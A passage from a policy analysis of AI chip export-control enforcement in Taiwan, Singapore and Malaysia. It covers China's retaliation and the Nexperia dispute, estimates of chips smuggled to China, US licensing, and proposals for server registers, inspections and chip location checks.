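Compliance also takes staff. TSMC now must check a customer's locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, even when the order comes through an intermediary in Europe or Japan. Data centres in Singapore will need to trace their clients' direct and indirect owners, according to Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. TSMC can spread the cost of this work over billions of dollars of sales, but a small cloud company may have to hire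 lawyers before it has earned anything from a new client.

Strict enforcement also requires more staff and work from governments. After the Toshiba case, Japan's trade ministry more than doubled its export-control staff. According to 聯合新聞網, Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that BIS itself was overloaded and needed many more enforcement officers. Malaysia's trade ministry has to review past shipments, build a register of chip buyers and draft a disclosure law. It started this work without import records.

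### How China has retaliated

China's measures against Taiwanese companies in 2025 appear to be a response to Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC in June, but the link is uncertain. On 9 July, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes with links to the military, including the aircraft maker Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation. The ministry justified the ban by accusing them of supporting Taiwanese independence, and announced it on the day Taiwan's annual military exercises began. The listing may have influenced the timing or the choice of an export ban, but China had other reasons to target defence companies.

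The Nexperia dispute did far more damage, and it did not start with an export control on chips. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of it on national security grounds. In October a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, over claims of mismanagement. The court later found signs that he had changed the company's strategy under the threat of upcoming sanctions, without consulting colleagues, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. (Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, and a US rule announced that September extended the restrictions to companies that a listed company owned.)

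China then blocked chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. China lifted the block after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November as a "show of goodwill".

But the company remained divided. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese plant. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan under China's anti-sanctions law. In August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for an estimated US$2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

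Wingtech has suffered too. Its revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026 and it lost 406 million yuan, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Some of the fall probably reflects sales that Wingtech can no longer count as its own. On 11 November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the order has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

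The Nexperia case shows how quickly China can act. China blocked exports within weeks, which hurt carmakers that had no part in the dispute. But the case is a poor guide to how China would react to a new Malaysian or Taiwanese export rule, because seizing control of a Chinese-owned company is a much greater provocation than requiring a permit for AI servers.

Malaysia has a lot of trade with China at risk. That trade was worth RM541.9 billion in 2025, or 17.7% of Malaysia's total trade, according to Malaysiakini. A 1% fall would be RM5.4 billion, more than the output Malaysia would lose in CIMB's worst case. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because trade figures include imports and the cost of materials, so Malaysia would earn only part of that sum as income. There is also no public sign that China has punished Malaysia or Singapore for enforcing chip controls.

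### Who pays?

Each policy has different losers within the country:

| Group | Costs of lax enforcement | Costs of strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Diverters profit, while honest traders face suspicious banks and suppliers | Permit applications, checks on buyers, delayed shipments |
| Data-centre operators | US licences and late deliveries, even for operators with no Chinese customers | Checks on clients' owners, loss of some Chinese tenants |
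| Chipmakers | Possible US fines if their chips reach a listed company | Lost Chinese orders, possible Chinese bans on supplies |
| Taxpayers | Less tax revenue if investment slows | Salaries for inspectors, police and prosecutors |

Lax enforcement persists partly because the people who profit from it do not suffer the consequences. A trader who diverts 70 servers keeps the profit, while the resulting US licence requirement applies to every local company that wants advanced AI chips. Most of those companies cannot see what the trader is doing, and before November 2026 few had a reason to ask their government to investigate.

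Under strict enforcement, by contrast, the losses are easier to see than the benefits. Exporters who lose sales know how much they have lost and can complain to the trade ministry. Companies that benefit from a secure supply of chips may never know that an airport inspection helped them. Taxpayers fund the inspectors either way, and would notice the effects only if the economy slowed.

Country-wide licence requirements penalise honest operators when others divert chips. Malaysian data centre operators therefore now have a strong interest in seeing smugglers caught, provided that a better enforcement record makes licences easier to get.

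### Why the three governments chose differently

Taiwan has promised the closest alignment with US controls, largely because its main industry depends on American customers and technology. It also relies on the United States for weapons. For TSMC, losing US orders or equipment would be far worse than losing the Chinese market. Even so, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Taiwan's leaders have been uncomfortable about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. Most of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and electronic parts, which helps explain why the ministry wants narrow controls and has taken so long over them.

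Singapore has less to lose in its data centres than Malaysia or Thailand. Natixis links about 15% of Singapore's data centre capacity to China, against more than 45% in the other two countries. Keppel, one of Singapore's largest operators, does not expect the US rule to affect it much. Singapore is more concerned about remaining a place where companies from any country can do business under predictable laws. If it enforced US controls as such, it would find it harder to refuse when China asked for the same. Prosecuting fraud and helping with US inspections lets it protect its supply of chips without accepting an obligation to enforce another country's controls. But it remains on the US list and has to negotiate access for its own companies.

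Malaysia is economically exposed to both the United States and China. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, the United States was the largest source of foreign investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. But China is the larger trading partner, and Chinese companies rent much of the computing power in Malaysian data centres. Estimates of their share range from 30% to about half because no one publishes tenant lists.

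This explains much of the gap between what Malaysian ministers say and what the law requires. Telling operators to follow US rules has few consequences for the government and can be done in a day. Adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List would be Malaysia's own decision, and Beijing could hold it responsible.

Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, sees an opportunity in tougher controls. He wants Malaysia to give its trade ministry more powers, market itself as a secure place for AI investment and encourage more local demand for computing power. David Black, who runs the research firm BlackBox, warns that a total US ban on chip exports would push partners towards Beijing. Licensing is much less restrictive than a ban, but if local operators cannot get licences, Malaysia will have less reason to give up Chinese customers for American chips.

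## How much diversion does this enforcement prevent?

No one has measured how many AI chips enforcement in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia keeps out of China. Researchers' central estimates of how many got through in the period up to the end of 2025 run to several hundred thousand. In 2026, customs officers in Malaysia and Taiwan stopped a little over a thousand. That number is small by comparison, but it excludes any shipments that enforcement deterred people from attempting.

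### How many chips got through?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the US research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

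The researchers estimated this total in two ways and combined the results. Their diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the researchers' model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

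The model then adds an allowance for undiscovered diversion. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been discovered, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. For example, if the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, the true total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate, 600,000 at 25%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

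The resale estimate instead starts with dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters can interview the sellers. It multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the diversion estimate.

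Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known one, for 2024. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's published comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

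| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | Zakaria: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Total chips | Zakaria: 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Total H100-equivalents | Zakaria: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and much of the resale estimate's method comes from the same work.

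Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded US$0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At US$280,000 for an eight-chip server, the price in one US indictment, the US$3.2 billion gap would equal about 91,000 chips. Some of the gap may not reflect diversion, because two countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third place such as Hong Kong. Ordinary servers may also account for part of the total.

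C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used six months of government records and counted only chips named in documents and trade data. It concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

### The US case over US$2.5 billion of servers

The Supermicro prosecution gives an idea of how much a single scheme can move. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an alleged front company in Southeast Asia bought US$2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which allegedly had them repackaged and sent to China.

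Prosecutors say at least US$510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 20 times the value of everything Malaysian customs seized at the airport in 2026. Prosecutors have not said how much of the US$2.5 billion reached China, but Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of it did.

Only one of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved.

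If the indictment is right, the servers passed through Taiwan and at least one other Asian country, and there is no public evidence that either stopped any of them. But the United States did not do much better. The scheme allegedly began in October 2023, and the Commerce Department inspection that the defendants allegedly tried to deceive came more than two years later. Missing such shipments therefore does not make a small customs service unusually bad at its job.

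### What can seizures show?

Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in 2026, and Taiwan's customs officers stopped 56 in the Keelung case. If each server held eight chips, as most servers of this type do, they held 1,264 chips in total. That is less than half of 1% of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates reached China in 2025, and about 1% of the low end of its range. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the years differ and Malaysia has not said where its servers were going.

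A 1% seizure rate would not mean that enforcement fails 99% of the time, because enforcement also deters smuggling. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 servers a year through a country and customs seizes 50. The government then hires more inspectors, smugglers send only 200 servers, and customs seizes 20. The share seized has doubled from 5% to 10%, and the number getting through has fallen from 950 to 180. A ministry that judged inspectors by the number of servers seized would wrongly conclude that their performance had declined.

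Seizure figures also omit sales that suppliers refused, such as any Megaspeed sought after Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. Resale prices may partly reflect these refusals. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. This markup suggests that smuggling is costly or that supply is short, and either way Chinese buyers get fewer chips for their money. However, a worldwide shortage would also raise resale prices.

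Discovering a scheme is also easier than stopping it. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they learn about earlier shipments that they can no longer recover. A government could therefore uncover a quarter of all diversion, the share assumed in the model, while stopping far less.

### Where do blocked buyers go?

Smugglers who lose one route may use another. US and Taiwanese prosecutors have described alleged routes through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong as well as Malaysia, and the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes one through Thailand. These cases show that smugglers have alternatives, but they don't show that stricter enforcement in one country pushed smugglers into another.

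Server rental offers a clearer example. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese company had previously rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian side asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reports. Singapore's controls changed the name on the rental contract, but the same company kept using the same chips.

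Traders can replace blocked shipments by going through another country, which reduces what any one government achieves. If Malaysia stops 100 servers and traders replace 70 of them through Thailand, China ends up with only 30 fewer. Replacing them still takes time and money, because the traders need a new front company and suppliers are likely to be more suspicious of a buyer with no history.

The estimates of smuggled chips exclude rented computing power, which could be larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. If Chinese companies rented just a tenth of these, they would be using 900,000, more than the central estimate for all smuggled chips. Most such renting was legal before the November 2026 rule introduced its control on data centres.

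For Washington, rented chips are less of a loss than smuggled ones because they stay outside China and the provider can end the contract. But this helps only if the provider knows who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the existing controls can't be enforced without a "know your customer" scheme, like the identity checks banks carry out.

Chinese-made chips can replace only a little of what the controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

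### Does licensing make smuggling less important?

Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved just over 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that the new licensing rule could allow one million chips, which is close to the approved total.

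The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more. Six months of licences therefore covered more computing power than the central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

Perhaps few of these chips have arrived. The committee's records marked the approved orders "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s. But Nvidia earned US$2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, Eastland reports, so lawful supply has not stopped completely.

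Even so, the approvals weaken the case for putting pressure on smaller states. Malaysia's two seizures amount to less than a thousandth of the chips BIS approved, yet Malaysia has to provide the inspectors and risk offending its largest trading partner. The choice of buyers also makes the US position harder to defend. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, then in November blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, which former US official Chris McGuire called "astonishing".

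The main reply is that the newest chips remain restricted and smugglers increasingly deal in them. A B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H200. Epoch AI estimates that B200s and B300s made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The Keelung servers and the rack found in Shanghai both held chips of this generation. A licence also lets the United States choose the buyer, limit the quantity and collect a fee (25% in the plan for the H200), none of which it can do with smuggled chips.

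This is a good reason for Malaysia or Taiwan to stop a B300 but a much weaker reason to stop an H200. An agency with few inspectors could sensibly concentrate on the newest models, even though US law restricts the re-export of both.

US licensing decisions can also change how much smuggling enforcers have to deal with. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than US$1 billion of AI chips into China over roughly the next three months. Banning a popular legal product gives its buyers a reason to turn to smugglers, although reporters may also have been looking harder by then.

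Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips in six months, about 12 times as many as smugglers are thought to have delivered in all of 2025. The applications probably exaggerate demand, since rival suppliers may have applied to fill the same order. But even if real demand was only a third of the number applied for, smuggling met a small part of it. The controls as a whole therefore seem to keep many chips out of China, probably mostly because manufacturers will not sell openly without a licence, rather than because of inspections in Southeast Asia.

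Congress may narrow the gap between US licensing and what the US asks of other countries. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Senate has included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Registers, customs data and inspections

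Even an agency too small to inspect every shipment can keep a register of AI servers. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers, few enough to track in an ordinary database of serial numbers, owners and addresses. Manufacturers would need to give the agency the serial numbers when they sell the servers, and the law would need to require owners to report any move or resale.

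With a register, an end-use check can be quick. An inspector picks serial numbers from it at random and asks the operator to produce those servers. If 10% are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If more than a third are missing, as the Megaspeed figures would imply, a sample of ten is almost certain to include one. Small thefts are harder to find. If 1% are missing, a sample of 30 would include a missing server only about a quarter of the time.

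The inspector also has to make sure that the machines are real. The Supermicro indictment describes non-working replicas, so the inspector should switch the servers on and check the chips' electronic identities as well as read the labels. Visits should come with little or no notice, because an operator with a week's warning could borrow servers from elsewhere.

Customs agencies could learn a lot by comparing their records. If Taiwan told Malaysia which AI servers were on their way, Malaysian officials could check that each one arrived and look for it in later export declarations. Even the gap between Chinese and Malaysian national totals could have prompted Malaysia to inspect more outgoing servers, though it did not identify any smugglers. Governments would need more precise tariff codes and an agreement on how to protect commercial information, and China has little reason to share details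 of individual shipments.

### Chip location checks and the US tracking bill

A chip could also help to confirm its own location. A trusted computer at a known address sends it a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds.

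A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. Location checks would therefore work best for deciding which data centres to visit. They would not show who was using a chip, so they would do nothing about renting.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. The method could be inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, so chips might never have to report their location.

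The measure was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, Eastland reports.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, though they never put that in writing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so operators could prepare for them, and its deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 version. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about random inspections is sound.

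Data-centre operators worry about privacy, because regular location reports could reveal how many chips a company has and when it moves them. Many Malaysian operators have promised their clients confidentiality. The reports would reveal less if they gave only the country, and a precise address only when something looked wrong.

Attackers might exploit any new function added to a chip. The risk is greater if the function can shut the chip down, but location checks do not need that ability. Customers may still doubt that a chip reports only its location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors". A hospital or ministry in Malaysia might also worry about equipment that a foreign company could track or shut down.

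Sovereignty is the most difficult objection for the smaller states. A US law would make machines in Singapore or Malaysia send reports to an American company or agency, perhaps without local officials' knowledge. Buyers could accept this as a condition of sale, but their governments would not have agreed to it. Singapore and Malaysia could ask to receive the same data at the same time as BIS, and to have their own officers carry out or attend any inspection. Without the data, their customs officers might not learn that a server had left the country until long afterward.
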